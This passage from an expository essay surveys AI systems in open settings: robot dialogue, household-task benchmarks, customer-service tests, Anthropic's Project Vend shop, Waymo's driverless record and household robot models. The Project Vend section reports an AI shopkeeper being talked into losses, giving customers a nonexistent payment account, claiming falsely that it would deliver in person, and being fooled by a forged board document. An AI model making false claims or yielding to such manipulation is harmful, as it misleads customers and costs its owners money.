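Among 190 interactions that the researchers analysed in detail, people accepted an offer 81 times, and in 44 of these cases they did something else in the same turn. Making the robot wait longer would not solve the problem. In 27 of the 44 cases the speaker paused first, for 0.7 seconds on average. People in conversation typically reply within about 0.2 seconds, so a robot that waited out these pauses would seem not to have heard. Khan and Thurow (2026), in *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile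 Robotics*, warn that results in this field depend heavily on the place and on local social norms, so the proportion might differ in a hospital or another country.

A designer could add a rule for "yes" followed by a request, but a robot that recognises 20 actions would have 400 ordered pairs to cover. Splitting a turn into parts avoids most of these rules, but it isn't always safe. In "Find *Avatar* and play it", for example, the second half makes no sense without the first.

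Other failures involved cues beyond the words people said. One man said hello to Pepper, wished it a nice day and kept walking. Pepper recognised the greeting, introduced itself and offered to help him as he left. The library's staff would have known from his stride that he didn't want a conversation.

Tisserand and colleagues chose this old-fashioned program because it was easy to control, and they say it may not represent the state of the art. Their study is strong evidence against scripted dialogue, but not against every kind of conversational robot. They expected language models to be better at handling several requests at once, but warned that a model might offer to accompany a visitor to the shelves even though the robot could only turn on the spot.

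### Sharing the housework

In *PARTNR*, Meta researchers Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) tested language models as household partners in simulation. They created 100,000 tasks in 60 simulated houses, such as clearing the candles from a dining table before bringing the plates. In one experiment, 129 people did some of these tasks alone, with another person, or with a simulated robot controlled by a language model.

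| Team | Tasks completed | Average steps | Share of the work done by the robot character |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | None |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 59%, under human control |
| Person and smaller, specially trained model | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |
| Person and larger, general model | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |

Adding a second person cut the number of steps by 22%. Adding the smaller model instead increased it by 13%, and adding the larger one increased it by 40%, although both models took over some of the work. Completion rates were high largely because people adapted to the models' mistakes. Slow computation, rather than poor teamwork, probably caused part of the delay, since the smaller model was 8.6 times faster and did better.

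Another experiment isolated the effect of coordination by replacing the person with a second language model. Two characters needed 2,298 steps when one model controlled both, but 3,295 when each had its own model, which was more than the 2,519 a single character needed alone. The separate models often repeated each other's work.

Chang and colleagues also report that the models completed 30% of tasks, against 93% for people. The 30% is a poor measure of teamwork because some failures came from the robot's vision and grasping software. With perfect vision and movement, the models completed 73%. They were versions of Llama 3.1 from 2024, so none of these numbers measures how well a model of late 2026 would share the housework.

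### Conversation without a script

Language models are the strongest counterexample to the claim that systems built from fixed data can't deal with people. By July 2025, about 700 million people were using ChatGPT, OpenAI's conversational program, each week and sending it about 18 billion messages. Nobody had listed those messages in advance. Users change the subject, make two requests at once, refer back to earlier remarks and correct themselves, and the program usually follows.

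Models can also handle sentences like Winograd's about the councilmen and the women. Researchers built a test from such sentences, and in a 2022 review, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Vid Kocijan and colleagues doubted that success on it proved common sense. But the original problem of choosing the right pronoun is no longer an obstacle for translation programs.

As with CLIP's pictures, the coverage of the training data explains part of the models' success. Companies trained them on an enormous number of conversations, explanations and arguments that people had already written. Further training with human ratings taught the models to answer helpfully. But new combinations of requests come up constantly, so near-copies of past conversations can't account for all of this success.

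The comparison with Pepper is slightly unfair, because typed chat removes one of Pepper's hardest problems. Users press a key to send a message, so the model doesn't have to decide whether a pause ends a turn. Users also tolerate misunderstandings and rephrase their questions, much as Kismet's visitors made sense of its babble.

### Customers with requests

In 2024 Shunyu Yao and colleagues at the software company Sierra released tau-bench, which tests whether a model can serve customers of a shop or an airline. The model receives the company's rules and software tools for looking up and changing orders. A second language model plays the customer, following private instructions about what the customer wants. The benchmark then checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state, so a model that converses pleasantly but books the wrong flight fails.

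GPT-4o, then one of the best models, solved fewer than half of the tasks. It was also inconsistent, and in the shop its chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts was below 25%. This stricter measure suits a service that many customers use, because a system that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts will get eight in a row right only 43% of the time.

A successor, tau²-bench, added a telephone company whose customers have to do part of the work themselves, such as changing a phone setting while the model guides them. At first, models did much worse when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled everything. But in February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 99.3% of the telephone tasks and 91.9% of the shop tasks, so the early failures are no longer good evidence of a permanent limit.

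An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, exposed a limit of the benchmark instead. A customer wanted to change a cheap ticket, which the airline's rules did not allow, so the expected answer was a refusal. The model proposed upgrading the customer to a better cabin, where tickets could be changed, and then making the change. The rules allowed both steps, but the benchmark marked this as a failure because its designers had not thought of it.

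The simulated customers also make the test easier than a real shop in some ways. They have a fixed purpose, and they don't come back the next day having learned which stories get them a refund.

### A shop among colleagues

In Project Vend, an experiment by Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop with real customers. The shop operated in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The model chose the stock, set the prices, searched for suppliers and answered customers' messages, while people did the physical work.

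The model found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order dangerous goods, but customers talked it into discounts and free items. After one asked for a tungsten cube, others made similar requests, and the model sold metal cubes at a loss. It offered a discount to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one pointed this out, it announced an end to the discounts but resumed them within days. It also told customers to pay into a nonexistent account and once claimed that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer. The shop's funds fell from about $1,000 to below $800.

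In a second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better records of costs and customers, and added another model as chief executive. The shop largely stopped making weekly losses and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures that in effect constrained the AI shopkeeper, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

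The envelope did not prevent every mistake. The model was ready to agree to a forward contract for onions until somebody pointed out that a 1958 US law prohibits such deals. When Andon Labs installed a similar shop at the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters persuaded the AI to give away stock, including a games console, partly by showing it a forged document supposedly from its board. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

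These customers enjoyed trying to fool the machine, which most shoppers wouldn't bother to do. The experiments were also small and used models from 2025. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in Vending-Bench 2, Andon's simulation of a year in the same business. That suggests much better management, but the people in the simulation aren't real, so the result doesn't show whether the newer model would have resisted the reporters.

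### Is free conversation free interaction?

The five things a designer can fix give a mixed answer.

| | Open conversation | tau-bench | Project Vend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and their states | Anything people can describe | Records in a database | Almost any product a customer might request |
| Actions | Writing a reply | Replies and a list of software tools | Ordering, pricing and messaging, with people to do the lifting |
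| Goals | Whatever the user wants, which may change | Fixed for each simulated customer | A profit for the owner, bargains for the customers |
| People's behaviour | Open | Simulated from instructions | Open, including tricks |
| Where a task begins and ends | The user decides | One customer's requests | Weeks of trading with no natural end |

Conversation leaves open how people behave, what their goals are and when the task ends, all of which SHRDLU's designers had largely fixed. It is a case of free interaction with people, and it is strong evidence against the idea that somebody has to list what people might say before a machine can respond sensibly. Project Vend also left the choice of products open and ran for weeks. The model had less trouble understanding its customers than keeping to a purpose that conflicted with theirs.

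But in conversation, the machine's actions are almost completely fixed, and objects appear only in people's descriptions. If a user writes that a glass is on the table, the model doesn't have to find the glass, and if it misunderstands, the user can usually correct it before anything breaks. With a language model, Pepper could have answered the question about coffee, but it would still have needed to see that the man who wished it a nice day was already walking away.

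## Driverless cars and the widening of their limits, 2004 to 2026

A language model can discuss almost anything but can't move objects. A driverless car can take only a few actions, mainly steering, braking and signalling, and its goal is always to get from one place to another, but it has to deal with whatever is physically on the street. Driving is also the largest test so far of whether engineers can extend a restricted system step by step into places full of people, because they have been trying for more than twenty years.

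### From the desert to an air base

In March 2004 the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million for the fastest driverless crossing of part of the Mojave Desert. DARPA reports that none of the 15 finalists completed the route. The best covered about seven miles, and according to the Los Angeles Times (2005) others "crashed, burned and tumbled into bushes". DARPA (2004) nonetheless told Congress that the event was a success.

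Nineteen months later, five of 23 vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course. The winner, from Stanford, took 6 hours and 53 minutes, averaging about 19 miles an hour. Sebastian Thrun, who had worked on the museum guide Minerva, led the team. The car's lasers measured the ground just ahead, and a program learned how the drivable part looked in camera images, then searched the images for similar ground farther away. The program kept learning as the surface changed, so nobody had to describe every kind of desert road in advance.

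The organisers had still fixed many of the conditions. R&D World's *It's Not a Mirage* reports that they gave the teams the route as a list of coordinates, but only two hours before the start. The course had no oncoming traffic, pedestrians or traffic lights.

DARPA's Urban Challenge of November 2007 added traffic. Vehicles had to merge, pass, park and cross intersections among other robots and human-driven cars on a former air base in Victorville, California. DARPA calls this the first time autonomous vehicles had dealt with both kinds of traffic in an urban environment. Of the 89 teams that applied, 35 reached the qualifying event and six finished the final. But the human drivers were professionals, DARPA supplied a map of the lanes and stop lines, and the course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

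In 2009 Thrun, by then at Google, started the project that became Waymo, and several other veterans of these races joined him. The same people used some of the same methods in a museum, then in a desert, on an air base and finally on public streets, which counts against the dead-end argument that progress on restricted systems doesn't accumulate.

### Declared limits

A driverless car's *operational design domain* is the written statement of the conditions in which it is designed to drive. It might include certain streets in Phoenix at any hour, in rain but not in snow. The company can widen it one condition at a time.

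Engineers also sort cars into six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, describes the top three levels. A car with "conditional automation" (Level 3) drives itself in certain conditions but may prompt a human to take over. A car with "high automation" (Level 4) needs no human in the conditions it is designed for, and one with "full automation" (Level 5) can drive wherever and whenever a person could.

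Waymo's taxis are at Level 4, and so is a shuttle that only circles one car park, because the level doesn't depend on the size of the domain. Nobody has yet built a Level 5 car, and if the dead-end argument holds for roads, widening the domain of a Level 4 car will never produce one.

A Level 4 car also has to detect when it is leaving its domain. MYCIN could not do this, as its advice on cholera showed.

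### Maps, remote help and stopping

Waymo begins work in a new city by mapping features such as lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. The car compares this map with its sensor readings to work out where it is, much as Minerva did. With the map, the car doesn't have to discover the layout of every junction as it arrives. But roadworks can make the map wrong overnight, so the car also has to detect when the street no longer matches it.

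The company then removes its safeguards in stages. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes the first stage as mapping and test drives with specialists at the wheel. Waymo explains in its posts about American cities that employees then ride without a driver, followed by people on a waiting list and then the public. In Dallas, Waymo took riders from its waiting list in February 2026 and opened to everyone in August, with freeway trips still to be added.

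When a Waymo car can't interpret a scene, it can send a question to a person in a remote office, such as whether a lane is closed. The person supplies information but doesn't drive the car. The rules of the 2005 desert race banned all human help, including remote help, so Waymo's cars are less independent in this respect than the vehicles in that race. Waymo says remote help has helped it expand safely.

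As a last resort, the car can slow down and stop, preferably at the side of the road. Drivers can usually stop when something puzzling happens, unlike surgeons or pilots. A car with a map, a remote helper and a safe way to stop can therefore work without being able to handle every situation, provided that such stops are rare enough and happen in the right places.

### How many miles are enough?

Deaths on the road are so rare that a car can drive for years without one and still be more dangerous than a human driver. Suppose that a car has the same unknown chance *r* of a fatal crash in every mile, and that the miles are independent. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash is

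(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*rn*).

By the usual 95% standard, the highest plausible value of *r* is the one that makes this chance 5%. Then *rn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons. By that rule, a surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can't rule out a 1% risk of death.

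Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to go that far. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles to collect if the rate were about the same as for human drivers.

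*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before they put them on sale. It calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's fleet is now much larger than the one in the report's example, and Waymo says it drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate it can cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, but the conclusion still holds because the cars are already carrying paying passengers.

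The formula also assumes that future miles will be like past ones. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, posted to an engineers' mailing list, Thomas (2016) points out that the driverless cars must face the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers they are compared with. Because of distribution shift, a fleet could drive 275 million perfect miles in Phoenix without showing much about how it would drive in Munich in January. A strict statistician might also restart the count whenever the company changes the software.

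### Waymo's record

Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, according to its safety page, it had completed 271.3 million driverless miles: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The service had spread to 14 cities by September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (UA.News) reports that paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026.

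Waymo's researchers compare its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those expected of average drivers over the same distance in the same areas. They find 82% fewer crashes that injured anybody and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The second figure means about three crashes, where average drivers would have had about 58. Three is few enough that luck could have affected the result, but even if Waymo's true average for that distance is nearly nine, the reduction would still be about 85%.

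| Type of injury crash | Expected with average drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 |

Front-to-rear crashes, in which one vehicle runs into the back of another, improved least and make up nearly half of Waymo's total. That may be partly because a car has little control over being hit from behind.

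Waymo is assessing its own safety record, so its methods need a close look. They have been published in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. One debatable step raises the injury figures for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes nationally that drivers never report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The reliability of a sample depends on how many miles and crashes it contains, and hardly at all on its share of the country's driving, so the complaint that 271 million miles is less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year is a weak one.

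The comparison has other, more serious limits. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car could beat it and still be worse than an alert, sober person. The comparison adjusts for the part of the city but not for the time of day. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little, and covers only cities with hardly any snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has already mapped.

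Waymo also considers its mileage too small for a separate comparison of deaths. It can't use the 3/*n* rule, since its cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. For indirect evidence, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Their software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulated drivers could behave only as the researchers had programmed them to, so driving on real streets provides better evidence.

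Within these limits, the results are strong evidence that the cars are safer than average drivers on the streets they use. The results also carry over well to new cities. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, and neither of the two newest cities in the comparison, Austin and Atlanta, has the highest rate.

### When an assumption failed

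On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to clear the road, as its designers intended after such a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

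The designers had assumed that leaving the traffic lane is safe after a minor collision, which is false if somebody is under the car. The fault was therefore in the safe stop, which was meant to handle failures in the rest of the system. Cruise changed the software on 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after a similar crash. California had already suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

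The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a weakness in remote assistance. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo said they got through more than 7,000 that day. But some cars also sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the answers were delayed, and cars blocked intersections until the company suspended the service.

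If 1,000 cars each request help once an hour and each answer takes half a minute, about eight people can keep up. If each car requests help every five minutes, the company needs 100 people. Remote assistance relies on cars getting into difficulty at different times, but a power cut affects them all at once. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they would request help less often when crossing intersections where the traffic lights were out.

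School buses were a more embarrassing problem, because the rule about them is simple. When a bus stops with its red lights flashing, other traffic generally has to stop so that children can cross. In Atlanta in September 2025, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and then drove around it. The school district in Austin had counted about 20 violations by early December. Waymo had assumed that its software could tell when it still had to wait for a bus. Waymo updated the software and recalled more than 3,000 cars, but the district reported further violations after the update.

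In 2026, driverless cars had trouble with water and roadworks. KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled vehicles in May after a flood washed one off a road in San Antonio. The software had presumably treated the flooded road as passable. By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

That same month Waymo was still expanding quickly, adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes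 the state's motor vehicle department on "recurring incursions" into active work zones. Similar incidents had occurred in May.

Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, but it stopped carrying passengers on all freeways and went back to testing there with specialists at the wheel. The failed assumption was probably that the cars could recognise when cones or police had overruled the usual lanes. Waymo's remedy so far has been to shrink its operational design domain. Stopping is also a poor fallback on freeways, because the traffic behind is moving fast, and Waymo's crash comparisons leave out freeways, so its good results on city streets offer little reassurance about them.

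### Does widening work, or are roads a special case?

This history can be read as evidence that gradual widening works. In 2004 no driverless vehicle got more than about seven miles through an empty desert, and in 2026 driverless taxis give half a million rides a week among cyclists, delivery vans and drunk pedestrians. Engineers added conditions a few at a time, and the crash rate stayed low in new cities. This is strong evidence against the claim that progress on restricted systems never leads to systems that work in open conditions. It is weaker evidence against the strong reading of the argument, because Waymo changed its designs as well as its data over those years, and a critic could call the result a different kind of system.

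Driverless cars may instead have succeeded because roads were unusually suitable. Governments had spent a century standardising them for human drivers, with lanes, signs, licences and traffic rules. Of the five things a designer can fix, three are almost entirely settled before a taxi company starts: the car's actions, its goal, and where a trip begins and ends. People's behaviour is partly settled too, since most stay on the pavement or on their own side of the road. If these conditions made driverless cars possible, their success is weak evidence that AI will work in places that lack them.

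The failures complicate both readings. If the dead-end argument is right, trouble should come from situations that nobody could have listed, and the Cruise crash is a fair example. But school buses, dead traffic lights, floods and roadworks are all covered in a learner's handbook. Waymo's engineers had certainly thought of most of these, but the cars still handled them unreliably, because getting a car to recognise a situation every time turned out to be much harder than listing it.

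The rules of the road don't fully explain the cars' success either. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van breaks the pattern that lanes and signs create, yet Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians than average drivers do. The cars must therefore respond well to much behaviour that the rules don't settle, although braking is usually the right response.

Evidence from less orderly streets would help to separate the two readings. Tesla's driverless taxis rely less on detailed maps than Waymo's, and the company had more than 1,500 vehicles registered in Texas by November 2026. KEDT reports Tesla's claim that its taxis have caused no injuries, but the claim leaves out crashes that Tesla blames on others, so it isn't comparable with Waymo's figures. Waymo's planned operations in London may provide more useful evidence, because pedestrians there can legally cross most streets wherever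 they like, and two drivers who meet on a narrow road with cars parked on both sides have to agree which of them will reverse.

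## Household robots in homes they have not seen, 2022 to 2026

Waymo can map a city's streets before it carries passengers there, and traffic rules make much of what its cars encounter predictable. A company that sold robots to a million households could not map every kitchen and test there for months. Since 2022, developers have instead tried to prepare robots for unfamiliar homes by training a large network on recordings from many places, often with pictures and text from the web. They then test it in homes it has no data from.

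### From captioned pictures to movements

In December 2022 Google announced RT-1, a neural network that controlled a wheeled robot with one arm. It learned from about 130,000 demonstrations that people recorded with 13 robots over 17 months, mostly in office kitchens. This was a lot of robot data for the time, but it covered only the kinds of object kept in those kitchens.

For RT-2, which followed in July 2023, Google started with a vision-language model, a network that had learned from internet images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Google then trained it further on robot demonstrations, with each movement written as text. The engineers divided the range of each quantity, such as how far the hand moves forward, into 256 steps, so a movement became a short string of whole numbers. The network could then output a movement the same way it output a sentence. Google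 called the result a *vision-language-action model*.

Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers put a can of Coke on a counter with photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. The robot did so, although she did not appear in the robot data. In Google's tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1.

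RT-2's developers reported that it learned no new movements from web data and only applied the skills in its robot demonstrations to new things. A network can learn from pictures what a corkscrew looks like and what people use it for, but not how hard to pull it.

Robot demonstrations are expensive, so in October 2023 researchers from 21 institutions pooled theirs in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. A version of RT-1 trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods that laboratories with little data had developed for their own robots, even though the pool included recordings from robots with different arms and grippers. Where a laboratory already had plenty of data, only a much larger network benefited from the pool. These results are some evidence against the view, common in developmental robotics,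 that a robot has to gain its experience through its own body.

### One instruction, step by step

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company whose founders include a member of the RT-2 team, released its first such model, π0, in 2024. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the next model, which controls a robot with wheels, a torso that moves up and down, four cameras, and two arms with simple grippers.

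Suppose somebody tells this robot to put the dishes in the sink. The program cuts the camera images into small patches and turns each patch, each piece of the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints into lists of numbers. The network uses these to output a short next step in words, such as "pick up the plate". A smaller part of the network, the *action expert*, then outputs one second of movement as 50 sets of 18 or 19 numbers. Each set gives target positions for the arms, grippers and torso and a speed for the wheels. Simple motor controllers carry out these movements, with no separate program to plan a path or check for collisions. The network then receives new images and produces more movements. When the wrist camera shows the rim of the plate between the fingers, the next movements should close the fingers.

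Let ℓ be the instruction, *o* the images and joint positions, *s* the step in words and *a* the movements. The model treats the choice of step and movements as

P(*a*, *s* | *o*, ℓ) = P(*a* | *o*, *s*) × P(*s* | *o*, ℓ).

The instruction therefore affects the robot's movements only through the step the network outputs. If a user adds "but leave Grandma's cup" and the network still outputs "pick up the cup", the action expert receives no information about the exception.

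The action expert starts with random numbers and corrects them in ten small stages. In training, engineers mix each recorded value *a* with a random value ω,

τ*a* + (1 − τ)ω,

where τ runs from 0 to 1, and the network learns to predict the difference between the two. If the recorded value is 0.8 and the random one is −0.2, the mixture at τ = 0.3 is 0.10, and the full correction from noise to movement is +1.0. In use, ten corrections of 0.1 each lead from −0.2 to 0.8.

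This method, *flow matching*, is useful because there is often more than one good movement. If half the demonstrators picked up a plate by its left edge and half by its right, a network that predicted the average would send the gripper to the middle, where it has nothing to close on. Flow matching starts from random values, so it can end up at either edge.

The rest of the training is mostly the behaviour cloning described earlier, so a robot's small errors can still lead it into situations that never came up in the demonstrations.

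### What a hundred homes taught π0.5

Physical Intelligence collected about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources. These included robot arms fixed in place in other homes, robots in laboratories, and pictures and text from the web. The network also learned from the instructions people gave as they talked the robots through chores one step at a time.

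Black and colleagues tested the robots in three homes that were not in the training data, and ran their more detailed comparisons in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were also new to the model. They scored the robots on four chores.

- **Dishes in the sink:** one point for picking up each of four dishes and one for putting it in the sink.
- **Item in a drawer:** one point each for picking up the item, opening the drawer, putting the item in and closing the drawer.
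- **Laundry in a basket:** one point for picking up a piece of clothing, one for getting it into or onto the basket, and one if it ended up fully inside.
- **Making a bed:** one point for covering the sheets with the blanket, one for each of two pillows, and two for neatness.

Black and colleagues usually ran each chore ten times. They report that the robots succeeded consistently at the first three chores in the real homes, where many runs took two to five minutes. They also report that the model could clean a whole kitchen or bedroom over 10 to 15 minutes. But a robot that moved half the dishes would score about 50%, so the scores don't measure how often the robots finished a chore. They also removed runs that they had cancelled because of robot failures, lack of time or other causes, which may have made the results look a little better than they would in a household.

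Their most informative experiment compared versions of the model trained on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 places. Each version learned from the same number of examples, so only the variety of places changed. The average score in the mock rooms generally rose as places were added. With 104, the model did about as well as a control version trained on data from the test rooms themselves. On these chores, an unfamiliar room was then almost no disadvantage, and the robot would probably have made most of its remaining mistakes in a familiar room too.

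This is close to the fair test of an extension because only the variety of the data changed, and the result favours the weak reading of the dead-end argument over the strong one. But the developers chose the four chores, all of which were in the training data, so the test covered new rooms and objects but no new chores.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) reports that variety in the mobile robots' data was also not enough by itself. A version trained only on that data, from all 104 places, did much worse than one that also learned from the other sources. The paper also gives the results of an experiment in which researchers put five objects in front of the robot and told it to move one of them to a drawer or a sink. They put the right object farther away than the others, so a robot that ignored the instruction would choose correctly only about 20% of the time.

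| Training data | Familiar kinds of object: chose the right one | Familiar kinds: put it in the right place | Unfamiliar kinds: chose the right one | Unfamiliar kinds: put it in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| No web pictures or text | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| No laboratory robots | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| No fixed arms in other homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

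The unfamiliar objects included a funnel, a pill bottle and safety goggles. The full model did better with them than with familiar kinds, presumably because they were easier to tell apart or grip, so comparing rows makes more sense than comparing columns. Web data made almost no difference for familiar kinds but raised success with unfamiliar ones from 74% to 94%. As with CLIP, the reason could be coverage, since the web has many pictures of goggles. Data from the arms in other homes helped even more, although those arms had no wheels and were a different type of robot.

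In another comparison, the robot did slightly worse when a human expert chose each step instead of the network, and worst when GPT-4 chose. The network had probably learned which steps it could get the robot to carry out, whereas GPT-4's training covered kitchens well but did not include this robot.

Black and colleagues describe several persistent failures. Some drawers had unfamiliar handles, and some cabinets were hard for the robot to open. The robot's arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe. It could also open and close a drawer several times while putting things away. The model used little memory of earlier events, which is a handicap in any job that requires remembering where a family keeps things.

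### Practice, new combinations and customers' data

Physical Intelligence followed this in November 2025 with π*0.6, which also learned from its own attempts. People took over when the robot was going wrong and showed it how to recover, much as in DAgger. Reinforcement learning favoured the actions that led to success. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, the company reported that the robot succeeded more than twice as many times per hour and had roughly half as many failures. The training mainly improved reliability at known tasks.

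Physical Intelligence focused more on new tasks in April 2026, when it introduced *π0.7*, a model it described as "steerable" (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the developers designed the model to recombine skills from its training and see early signs that it does so. This matters for the dead-end argument because nobody is going to record demonstrations of every combination of skills. A robot that reliably managed combinations missing from its data would be strong evidence against the third premise, but the company claims only "early signs" of recombination.

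In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering its models to other companies. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) explains that a customer uploads data, has the model trained further on it, and runs the result on its own robots. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* reports that a rival, Generalist, opened a similar waiting list the same day. Physical Intelligence says its latest model needs less customer data than before, but customers still supply examples of their own jobs. This suggests that dependable work from these models usually comes from fitting them to a setting that is already known.

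### Thirty homes near San Francisco

Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, ran the largest test in unfamiliar homes so far. In September 2026 it reported on Helix 2.5, a network that controls the robot's whole body. Its predecessor, Helix 02, could unload a dishwasher but depended on data from the places where it would work.

Figure took the robot to 30 homes where it had collected no data. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the rules Figure set beforehand. In one task, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute per toy. In another, it had to fold towels so that the four corners came within an inch of meeting, in at most three minutes each. In the third, it had to make a bed, with the pillows and both corners of the duvet in the top third and the fabric smooth. None of the toys,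 towels or bedding had appeared in the data used to teach the tasks. Figure gave no partial credit and counted a run as a failure if a person stepped in for safety.

The robot completed 237 of 420 runs, or 56%, according to the columnist Alexander Levi in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. The margin of error from chance alone is about five percentage points either way, and larger if runs in the same home tended to have similar results.

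Figure's scoring was much stricter than Black and colleagues'. If a robot has a 96% chance of handling each of 14 toys correctly, and its mistakes are independent, it will clear the whole room only 56% of the time (0.96¹⁴). If it earned a point for each toy instead, the same robot would average 96%. Both scores are accurate, but a parent who still has to put away a missed toy may care more about the lower one.

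Helix 2.5 learned first from Index, Figure's collection of phone and wearable-camera videos of people going about everyday activities, whereas most models of this type start from a network trained on web pictures and text. Levi reports Figure's claim that more than 86,000 people contribute each week and that the collection grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. That rate is equivalent to about 2,100 people filming at once. The network then learned the three tasks from separate data collected elsewhere.

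To measure the effect of Index, Figure trained an identical network on the task data alone, starting from random values. That network succeeded in only 8% or 9% of runs, depending on the report. This is good evidence that the videos helped, but the network was a weak baseline. Starting from web pictures and text, as Helix 02 did, would have better tested whether videos of people are the best preparation.

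Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has independently reviewed the numbers. Figure also posted about four hours of video. *Figure新模型来了* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix, describes the robot failing to grasp the last of the scattered objects, then succeeding from another angle. The robot also took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

If the results hold up, the robot handled objects and rooms that nobody had prepared for it, which Shakey could not have done. Figure still defined the three tasks, their end points and the standard for success in advance. The scoring did not cover how the robot behaves around the people who live in a home, such as a child who takes a toy back out of the basket.

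### Small changes to familiar tasks

Other researchers have found models of this kind surprisingly brittle. Many of their tests use LIBERO, a 2023 set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Researchers usually train a model on about 50 demonstrations of each task, then test it on the same tasks in almost the same scenes. By 2025 the best models succeeded more than 95% of the time.

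In October 2025 Senyu Fei and colleagues released LIBERO-Plus, which changes the tasks in the LIBERO benchmark in seven ways: camera angle, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background, the arrangement of objects and image noise. Physical Intelligence's π0 had scored about 94% on the original tasks. It scored 85% under new lighting, but only about 14% with changed camera angles and 6% with changed starting positions.

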